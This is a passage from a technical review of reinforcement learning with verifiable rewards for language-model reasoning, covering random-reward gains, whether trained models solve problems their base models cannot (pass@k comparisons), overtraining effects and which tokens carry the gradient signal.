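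Chen and colleagues also got gains from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients became too large and performance collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have had the test in its training data, did not gain in the same way. They conclude that the gains depend on how strong the model already is on the training questions. But they acknowledge that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

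Their mathematical account is also incomplete. It measures how much advantage random rewards take away from correct rollouts, and shows that this loss is smaller for a model whose rollouts are mostly correct. But in the same calculation, the correct rollouts' net advantage averages zero no matter how many there are. The account can therefore explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve.

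The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) described the question as open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. It also pointed out that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided some of these differences by comparing saved versions of a single model, OLMo-2 7B, from different points in its pretraining. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the answers could not have leaked. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. After 3.9 trillion, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average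 of 26.8 points.

That average came mainly from four of eight runs, which reached 59% or more. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Someone without correct answers to test on couldn't tell a good run from a bad one. Still, these results show that random rewards can help without leaked answers.

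Mao and colleagues also gave two versions of the model the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The version from mid-training gained more on average than the one from the end of pretraining, whichever version had written the rollouts, so the quality of the rollouts can't fully explain the difference. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Since the training text contained no problems to solve, this gain must have come from making existing abilities easier to use. Mao and colleagues allow that the model may just have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

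The training questions can determine whether this helps or harms. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, and its mathematics scores rose. When they used 10,000 varied user requests instead, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. An OLMo 3 model trained with random rewards on the 100 mathematics questions became slightly more certain of its answers, but its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%. It mostly kept its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. The two sets of questions differ in both size and subject, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

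### Changing the starting probability

Comparisons between model families leave many differences uncontrolled. For a more direct test, Clay and colleagues changed how often a model produced a particular answer before reinforcement learning began. In the film-quotation task, they fine-tuned some copies of each model on a mixture that contained the target quotation 20% of the time, and trained other copies against producing it. They did the same with the answer to one AIME 2025 problem. All the copies then received the same kind of all-or-nothing reward.

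| Model and task | Raised beforehand | Unmodified | Lowered beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 26.6% → 85.9% | 3.9% → 10.2% | 0% → 0% |

Each cell gives the success rate before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B never learned the quotation by itself but learned it perfectly after fine-tuning had made it common. Suppressing a behavior that Qwen2-7B would otherwise have learned left its success rate at zero. These results fit the idea that training can reinforce only what appears in the rollouts, though the extra fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways too.

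A starting probability high enough for one task could be too low for another. Training raised the success rate on the quotation from 3.5% to near-perfect, but on the AIME problem only from 3.9% to 10.2%. A quotation is one fixed string, whereas a model can reach a mathematical answer in many ways, so each success on the AIME problem may do less to make the next one likely.

A more informative reward also changed the outcome. Clay and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model award partial credit for five steps towards the AIME solution. With this reward, the unmodified model reached 92.2%. The suppressed model still never gave the right answer, although its average reward rose to about 0.6, the score for completing all five steps or for one particular near miss. Clay and colleagues take the 92.2% as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behavior, and report that the model combined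 partial steps into solutions unlike the one used in fine-tuning. But the unmodified model already solved this problem about once in 25 attempts, and designing the reward required knowing the solution's steps in advance.

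## From April 2025: does the trained model solve anything the base model cannot?

In the film-quotation experiments, reinforcement learning strengthened an answer only if the model already produced it occasionally. In April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute over whether this also holds for mathematical reasoning. The paper compared trained models with their base models over hundreds of attempts per problem. With enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than the trained models.

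### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained all of these with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues added two models with high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME, and the models usually made 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem.

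The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics problems with images, where the trained model was compared with the instruction-tuned model it started from.

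Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. With seven attempts per problem, the base model's average success rate is 52%, compared with 50% for the trained model. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model remains at 50%. This final gap comes entirely from the problem the trained model can no longer solve, since both models solve the other one.

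To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems, and kept another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
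| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at k = 256 came later. A comparison of six algorithms uses GRPO's scores from step 150. In that comparison, PPO and two others scored slightly above the base model on the test problems at k = 256, so a loss there isn't inevitable, at least early in training.

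Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues sampled a trained model more randomly until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001, which should keep the model closer to its starting point, made pass@128 much worse.

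### Whether the base model already had the answers

Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a sample of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

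They then measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ that a model gives to an answer's tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The trained model wrote 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. Their perplexities under the base model were similar to the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model seemed quite likely to write such answers itself.

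This evidence is weaker than it looks, both because it rests on two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten of them a probability of 0.001 each instead of nearly 1. The perplexity rises by only about 7%, but the base model becomes $10^{30}$ times less likely to write the whole answer. So if training changes only a small share of positions, perplexity could easily fail to show it.

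Distillation, in which a model learns by SFT from a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that distillation adds new reasoning and RLVR doesn't. But distillation trains a model on complete solutions, whereas RLVR only gives it feedback on whether its own attempts were right.

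### Answers gained and lost

A fall in average pass@k could mean that a model stopped solving ten problems and solved no new ones, or that it stopped solving thirty and solved twenty new ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore compared the base and trained models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). They recorded whether both models, only one or neither gave an accepted answer at least once, usually in 1,000 or more attempts. The questions covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and puzzles.

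| Trained model | Both solved | Only trained model solved | Only base model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Overall, every model tested lost more questions than it gained, but each gained some. The base models could already solve more than half of the questions, so there were more to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7% of the questions its base model could solve and gained about 6% of those it couldn't.

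In May 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues presented ProRL as evidence that long training does extend what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier studies had trained on a single subject and stopped too soon. They started with a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained it for an unusually long time, and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty so that the trained model could keep changing. Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*.

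On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL was right on 96% of single attempts and its base model on 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On three other puzzle types, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. Of the 48 questions that only the second version of ProRL solved, 39 were outside mathematics. Long training therefore let the model solve some new questions, mostly puzzles and other non-mathematical tasks, but it also made the model fail on a larger number that the base model could solve.

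Wu and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison with distillation. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, both on the same mathematics dataset. With 256 attempts, the SFT copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO copy solved fewer on four and more on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, the DAPO copy solved more problems than the SFT copy with one attempt (41% against 36%) but fewer with 256 (55% against 67%, with the base model at 63%). The same base model could therefore have learned to solve more of these problems if it had been given worked solutions to imitate.

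### Right answers from faulty reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and pass@k would count that as a success. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that lucky answers inflate the base models' scores at large k. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the usual pass@k formula but counts only samples in which both the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) and the answer are correct.

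They applied CoT-Pass@K to Qwen2.5-32B and the version trained with DAPO. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8B reasoning model judged each one several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

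Yue and colleagues tried to rule out correct answers reached by luck by reading solutions themselves. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K questions that it rarely got right. For AIME 2024, they removed the questions that were easy to guess and looked at the hardest remaining ones that each model had solved. The base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

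The automated judge covers far more solutions but is more open to error. It has to decide whether reasoning is complete as well as accurate, so it might mark down terse but valid solutions, which a base model may write more often. However, the trained model still scored highly when Wen and colleagues accepted only solutions that passed every check. Guessing probably explains much of the crossing on AIME, but it is a poor explanation for the crossing on programming tasks.

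Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantage of a rollout with correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

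which is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$. If the three values are 20%, 90% and 10%, correct reasoning has an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning −0.36. But when $p_c$ is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The proof shows how sound reasoning becomes more common, which is still sharpening in the broad sense.

### Tasks the base model fails at every k tested

Whether the curves cross also depends on the model and the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves for a 7B model trained on several subjects crossed on AIME, but those for a 32B model never did. Yue and colleagues had found a crossing on AIME for DAPO-32B, so model size alone doesn't determine the result.

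A task that the base model always fails would make a clearer case for new abilities. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such tasks from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen any of the solutions in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

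Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because every rollout failed and every advantage was zero. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. Performance improved at first but soon leveled off, with almost no program passing every test. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then quickly rose to nearly 100%. The partial rewards had made successes just common enough for GRPO to learn from. On a harder family of puzzles, partial rewards never produced a full solution.

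A success rate that rises from zero in 128 attempts to nearly 100% is hard to describe as sharpening of complete answers. The model may still have assembled its solutions from smaller skills it already had, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new reasoning by combining such skills.

A few demonstrations can also start the process. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the problems at the limit of its ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then ran GRPO. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied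 some new solutions, so the gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find them by itself.

### Overtraining on solved problems

In June 2026, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that researchers had drawn the wrong conclusions from falling pass@k curves about what models learn. In their view, RLVR makes new problems solvable, but most of its updates go to problems that no longer matter for pass@k at large k, and these updates harm performance elsewhere.

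For a problem with success rate $p$, the benefit of a small increase in $p$ is the derivative of pass@k:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1-(1-p)^k\Big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For k = 1, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate $p$ is 1 everywhere, so going from 80% to 81% adds as much as going from 0% to 1%. For k = 256, the derivative is 256 at $p=0$ but only about $4\times10^{-13}$ at $p=1/8$. Raising a problem's success rate from zero to 0.1% adds about 23 points to its pass@256, while raising it from 1/8 to 1 adds practically nothing.

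With eight rollouts per problem, the lowest possible nonzero observed success rate is 1/8. If that were the true rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row would be $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $1.4\times10^{-15}$. By this estimate, if even one of the eight rollouts succeeds, pass@256 for that problem is already essentially 1 and cannot meaningfully improve.

One success in eight rollouts doesn't prove that the true success rate is near 1/8. A problem with a rate of 0.5% has a pass@256 of only 72%, yet about 4% of its groups will contain a success. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues start by treating all success rates as equally likely, then average the derivative over them, weighted by how likely each rate is after eight rollouts. The average is 8.73 after no successes, 0.27 after one and less than 0.01 after two or more. On a very hard training set, where most true rates are close to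 zero, one success would leave more room to raise pass@256 than these figures suggest.

Training on a problem the model already solves can still do harm, because the updates keep favoring whichever correct answers the model samples most and also change the parameters that every other problem depends on. According to Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, the problems most at risk are those the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can often solve within 256 attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. The problem therefore rarely produces an update that would protect its correct answers, while easier problems keep changing the model. When Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with GRPO, the model lost the ability to solve some problems of this kind. Applying a KL penalty only to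 problems the base model failed in all eight attempts preserved more of them.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. By the end, the share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight had risen from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided only about half of the total drop from the base model's average pass@256 of 79.7%, because the rest had already happened while pass@1 was still improving.

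### Problems that became solvable

Yuan and colleagues checked whether the overall decline hid any gains by following 265 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of ordinary training, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 new attempts. After 20 epochs, it solved 38.

Some of these gains must be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of showing no success in one batch of 256 attempts and a 63% chance of showing at least one in the next, even if the model doesn't change. Yuan and colleagues calculate how often luck alone would put all of $c$ successes in the later of two equal batches:

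$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

This probability is 50% for one success, 25% for two, 3% for five and less than 1% for seven. Of the 70 problems solved after two epochs, 43 had only one success and three had five or more. About a quarter of the 265 problems had successes at two or more checkpoints in a row, but a problem with a constant success rate of 1 in 256 would often do the same. Sampling the base model a second time would show how many of the 265 it solves without further training.

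The losses are much better established than the gains. After 20 epochs, the trained model solved none of 152 problems that the base model had solved, out of 711, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. If the success rates hadn't changed, chance would have produced about as many losses as gains, but there were 152 losses and 38 gains. The net loss is clear, and there is some evidence of a few real gains.

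In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with a particular number of successes among the eight rollouts. Using only problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Using problems with more successes tended to lower it, generally by a larger amount the more successes they had.

Under GRPO, groups without a success would have produced no update. This experiment instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group's average, so training could only lower the probability of the wrong answers it sampled. This raises the probability of other answers, some of which may be correct, but it doesn't show the model a correct solution. The base model could probably already solve many of these problems given enough attempts. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still has no success in eight rollouts 87%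 of the time. The experiment is good evidence that updates on solved problems cause the decline, but the rise could come from making solutions the base model rarely produced more likely.

Yuan and colleagues turned the analysis into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating. It weights each problem by the average derivative described above, calculated for k = 16 instead of 256, and skips problems with four or more successes out of eight. It also reduces the reward for correct answers to 0.3.

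| Pass@256 | Base model | Ordinary training | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method kept most of the improvement in pass@1, although GRPO scored about two points higher on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. On the three larger benchmarks, it did little more than restore pass@256 to the base model's level. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30 and comes from a single training run.

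### What a fall in pass@k can show

A fall at large k shows that, on average, the trained model is less likely than the base model to reach an accepted answer within k attempts. This matters to anyone who samples many answers and can check them, for example by running a program's tests. The trained model may still have learned something new, because losses on some problems can outnumber gains on others. It may also still be able to produce the solutions that seem lost, since a model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could have a success rate of about 1%.

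A rise is just as hard to interpret. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during the training of OLMo-2-1B. They still concluded that the model's reasoning hadn't changed, because simple classifiers applied to its internal activations detected planted mistakes no better at the end of training than at the start. That doesn't rule out new solutions, since a model could learn to solve more problems without getting better at representing errors.

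Checking the individual problems that improved is more informative than comparing averages. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples, and its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%. For those problems, training made the model more reliable at something it could already do. To show that training added a new ability, researchers need tasks that they know in advance require a strategy the base model lacks, and they tried to build such tasks in several controlled experiments in 2026.

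## From May 2025: which tokens carry the training signal

From May 2025, researchers weakened or removed the updates from particular tokens to learn which parts of the rollouts changed the model. Comparing pass@k before and after training doesn't show this. The first two studies supported opposite approaches. Yang and colleagues got better results by weakening the updates from improbable tokens. A month later, Wang and colleagues got better results by training only on high-entropy tokens, many of which are improbable.

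### The gradient of a single token

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model first computes a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

At the first update from a batch of rollouts, a sampled token's gradient is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of $\log p_k$. With respect to the token's own logit, that gradient is

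$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_k} = 1 - p_k$$

The gradient on a token's logit is therefore scaled by a factor of 0.80 when the token's probability is 0.20, and by 0.01 when it is 0.99. Given the same advantage, the gradient for the less probable token is 80 times as large. When a model is already nearly certain of a token, raising its logit hardly changes the probability. The same factor applies to negative advantages, so training is also slow at first to lower the probability of a token the model is nearly certain of.

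Yang and colleagues extended this from the logits to the rest of the network. They proved that the size of the gradient reaching any layer lies between two limits, both proportional to $1-p$. The limits depend on how much each later layer can shrink or stretch a signal. Over dozens of layers they could be far apart, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a less probable token has a larger gradient. Their measurements on a 7B Qwen model are more convincing, because the size of the gradient over all the parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$.

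Improbable tokens and high-entropy tokens overlap, but they aren't the same. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 at one position, while at another position one token has 0.99 and the other 0.01. Averaged over what the model might sample, the pull is 0.5 at the uncertain position and about 0.02 at the confident one. But one time in a hundred, the model samples the rare token at the confident position, and its pull is then 0.99, almost twice that of either token at the uncertain position. Because this token is improbable but its position has low entropy, a rule based on probability treats it differently from a rule based on entropy.

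### The case for weakening improbable tokens

Yang and colleagues mainly used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is who from the inhabitants' statements. They found that updates from improbable tokens also moved the probabilities of tokens the model was already confident about. An update from only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 produced nearly the same overall pattern of changes as an update from all of them.

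This interference can move a confident token's probability in the wrong direction. After one step of plain gradient descent, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with probabilities above 0.75 and a positive advantage had become more probable. Each of these probabilities can change only a little, but the changes multiply over an answer with hundreds of such tokens.

One of the two remedies in the paper, Advantage Reweighting, replaces each advantage $A$ with

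$$\big[\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\big]A$$

With the $\alpha$ of 0.3 used for the puzzles, a token with probability 0.20 keeps 76% of its advantage, and one with probability 0.99 keeps almost all of it. The correction is mild, since the less probable token still has about 61 times the pull of the other, down from 80. The other remedy, Lopti, splits the tokens at a probability of 0.5 and updates the model on the improbable ones first. If that step lowers the probability of a likely token when it should have raised it, the token's gradient grows, and the next step corrects it more strongly. Reversing the order made training do worse than ordinary GRPO and eventually collapse.

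On the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved on GRPO by 35.9% for a 3B Qwen model, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. Most of the benefit came on puzzles with more inhabitants, where correct rollouts are scarcer. The gains were much smaller in mathematics, where reweighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 39.0% to 40.0% with one training set and from 39.8% to 41.1% with another, and combining the two methods added nothing. The best value of $\alpha$ for mathematics was 0.1, while on the puzzles, values outside 0.2 to 0.3 could make results worse than GRPO's.

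Yang and colleagues also tried removing the high-probability tokens from the puzzle updates, and performance fell sharply. They concluded that these tokens matter even though their gradients are small. This seems to contradict what Wang and colleagues found a month later.

### Sampling and training at the high-entropy positions

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* started from the entropy measurements described earlier, in which a fifth of the tokens were above 0.672 nats. To test whether these tokens matter for reasoning, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens above and below that threshold. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value above 1 evens out the probabilities and a value below 1 exaggerates their differences. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, lowering the temperature hurt performance much more for the high-entropy tokens than for the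 others. Raising it did far less harm for the high-entropy tokens than for the others, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

They take this as confirmation that high-entropy tokens act as forks in the reasoning, but much of the result would follow from the shape of the distributions. At a position with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, halving the temperature raises the likelier token to 0.9999, which changes almost nothing. Doubling the temperature gives the unlikely token a 9% chance, and an answer has thousands of such positions where it can go wrong. The test shows that a model needs to remain certain at the positions where it is already certain, but it is weaker evidence that the uncertain positions decide whether an answer is right.

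Wang and colleagues next checked whether training changes where the model is uncertain. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO and had the trained model answer questions from six mathematics benchmarks. Then they computed the entropy at every position of those answers under the base model and under versions saved during training. After 1,360 steps, 86.67% of the positions in the trained model's top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy rose most at the positions where it started highest and barely changed at the others.

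So the trained model's predictions are uncertain in mostly the same places as the base model's. It could still choose different tokens there, and researchers measured this in 2026 by comparing the two models' probabilities directly.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and set the other tokens' terms in the DAPO objective to zero. The model still wrote complete answers, and the reward still depended on the final result. The probabilities of the excluded tokens could still change through the shared parameters. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested each on the six benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

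| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Change | Change on AIME 2024 | Change on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59% | 70.69% | +4.10 | +7.71 | +11.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40% | 64.39% | +2.99 | +5.21 | +4.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71% | 54.23% | +0.53 | +1.25 | +0.83 |

The first three columns of figures are averages over all six benchmarks. For the 32B model, most of the gain comes from the two AIME sets. The 11-point gain on AIME 2025 is equivalent to only a little over three problems. The gains on MATH-500 and Minerva were 0.5 and 0.1 points.

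Training only on the remaining 80% of the tokens did much worse, although Wang and colleagues show this run only for the 8B model. They also tried keeping the top 10% or 50%, and the 8B model scored about the same with either as with 20%. For the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using every token was clearly worse.

Their explanation is that updates on low-entropy tokens reduce exploration. Keeping 20% of the tokens left the model with higher entropy during training than keeping 10%, 50% or all of them. It also made the answers longer, by 24% for the 32B model, 61% for the 14B and 37% for the 8B. Longer reasoning might explain part of the larger models' gains, but the 8B model hardly improved even though its answers also grew longer.

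Wang and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems and on a model from outside the Qwen family. The 32B model, still trained only on mathematics, did better on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench when training used the top 10% or 20% of tokens than when it used all of them. The scores fluctuated so much during training that Wang and colleagues smoothed the curves before comparing them. The model from outside the family, Llama-3.1-8B, got only about 1% of the training questions right and soon began repeating words, so they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B and then ran reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. Training on only the top tokens again scored higher, but both versions did so poorly on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing. The test is also weak evidence about other model families, because the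 Llama model had just learned to reason by imitating a Qwen model.

### Two updates or sixteen

In June 2026, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* offered a way to reconcile the two results. Yang and colleagues made 2 updates from each batch of rollouts, while Wang and colleagues made 16. By the sixteenth update, the model is learning from text that a noticeably older version of it wrote. Researchers call this off-policy training, as opposed to on-policy training, which uses the current model's own rollouts.

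At the first of these updates, clipping has no effect and improbable tokens pull hardest. Each update then shifts the logits a little. To a first approximation, a shift of $\Delta z$ in a token's own logit changes its ratio by $(1-p)\Delta z$, so the ratios of improbable tokens spread out faster. The paper predicts that the variance of the ratio is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. In a sample of about 54,000 tokens, the best fit was

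$$\text{Var}(r) = 0.00501\,(1-p)^{1.90}$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.064 for a token with a probability of 0.1, and 0.008 for one with a probability of 0.9. The spread grows as updates accumulate, so the improbable tokens are the first to reach the clipping limits and stop contributing. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with 16 updates per batch, DAPO clipped 35–50% of the tokens with a probability below 0.4, but only 5–15% of those above 0.8.

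To find out which tokens dominate once clipping has acted, the paper derives an expected contribution for a token of probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid p] = (1-p)\;\mu(p)\;H(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of the log-ratio at that probability, and $\mu$ describes how closely changes in the ratio follow the advantage. $H$ combines the growth of the ratios with the effect of clipping, and isn't entropy in this formula. While the spread is small, $H$ is about $\tau^2$, so it gives improbable tokens more weight. As the spread grows, $H$ peaks and then falls towards zero. Improbable tokens pass the peak first, and then more probable ones can contribute more. The paper calls this switch a gradient dominance reversal.

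Improbable tokens can produce large gradients. On their own, tokens with probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 4.09 times as large as the full gradient, compared with 3.4 times for high-entropy tokens and half for tokens with probability above 0.8. A group's gradient can be larger than the full gradient if the other tokens' gradients partly cancel it, or if it is averaged over fewer tokens. The gradient from improbable tokens was also closer in direction to the full update than the gradient from high-entropy tokens was. As GRPO training became more off-policy, the contribution of improbable tokens to the gradient norm fell sharply and probable tokens became dominant.

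Clipping changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. The clipped off-policy gradient was nearly the same size as an on-policy gradient, but their main directions differed by an average of 47 degrees. Without clipping, the off-policy gradient was about 200 times larger.

On this account, Yang and colleagues were right to weaken improbable tokens because, with 2 updates, those tokens still dominated and made training unstable. With 16 updates, clipping had already removed many of them. Selecting by entropy could also avoid the tokens most likely to be clipped, which the paper found were mostly improbable tokens at low-entropy positions, like the 1% choice in the earlier example. The paper's formula explains only part of this pattern, since for a given probability, the variance of the ratio at a low-entropy position is at most twice that at a high-entropy one.

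The derivation also assumes that ratios always rise for tokens with positive advantages and fall for those with negative ones. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than half of the confident tokens with positive advantages rose, so the assumption fails for the tokens that are supposed to take over. The amount of clipping also depends on more than the number of updates. With the fitted spread of 0.064, tokens would rarely pass a limit of 0.2, and Chen and colleagues found clipping on at most 0.2% of tokens in their experiments with random rewards. A recipe with 16 updates but little clipping might therefore show no reversal.

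### Both methods in other hands

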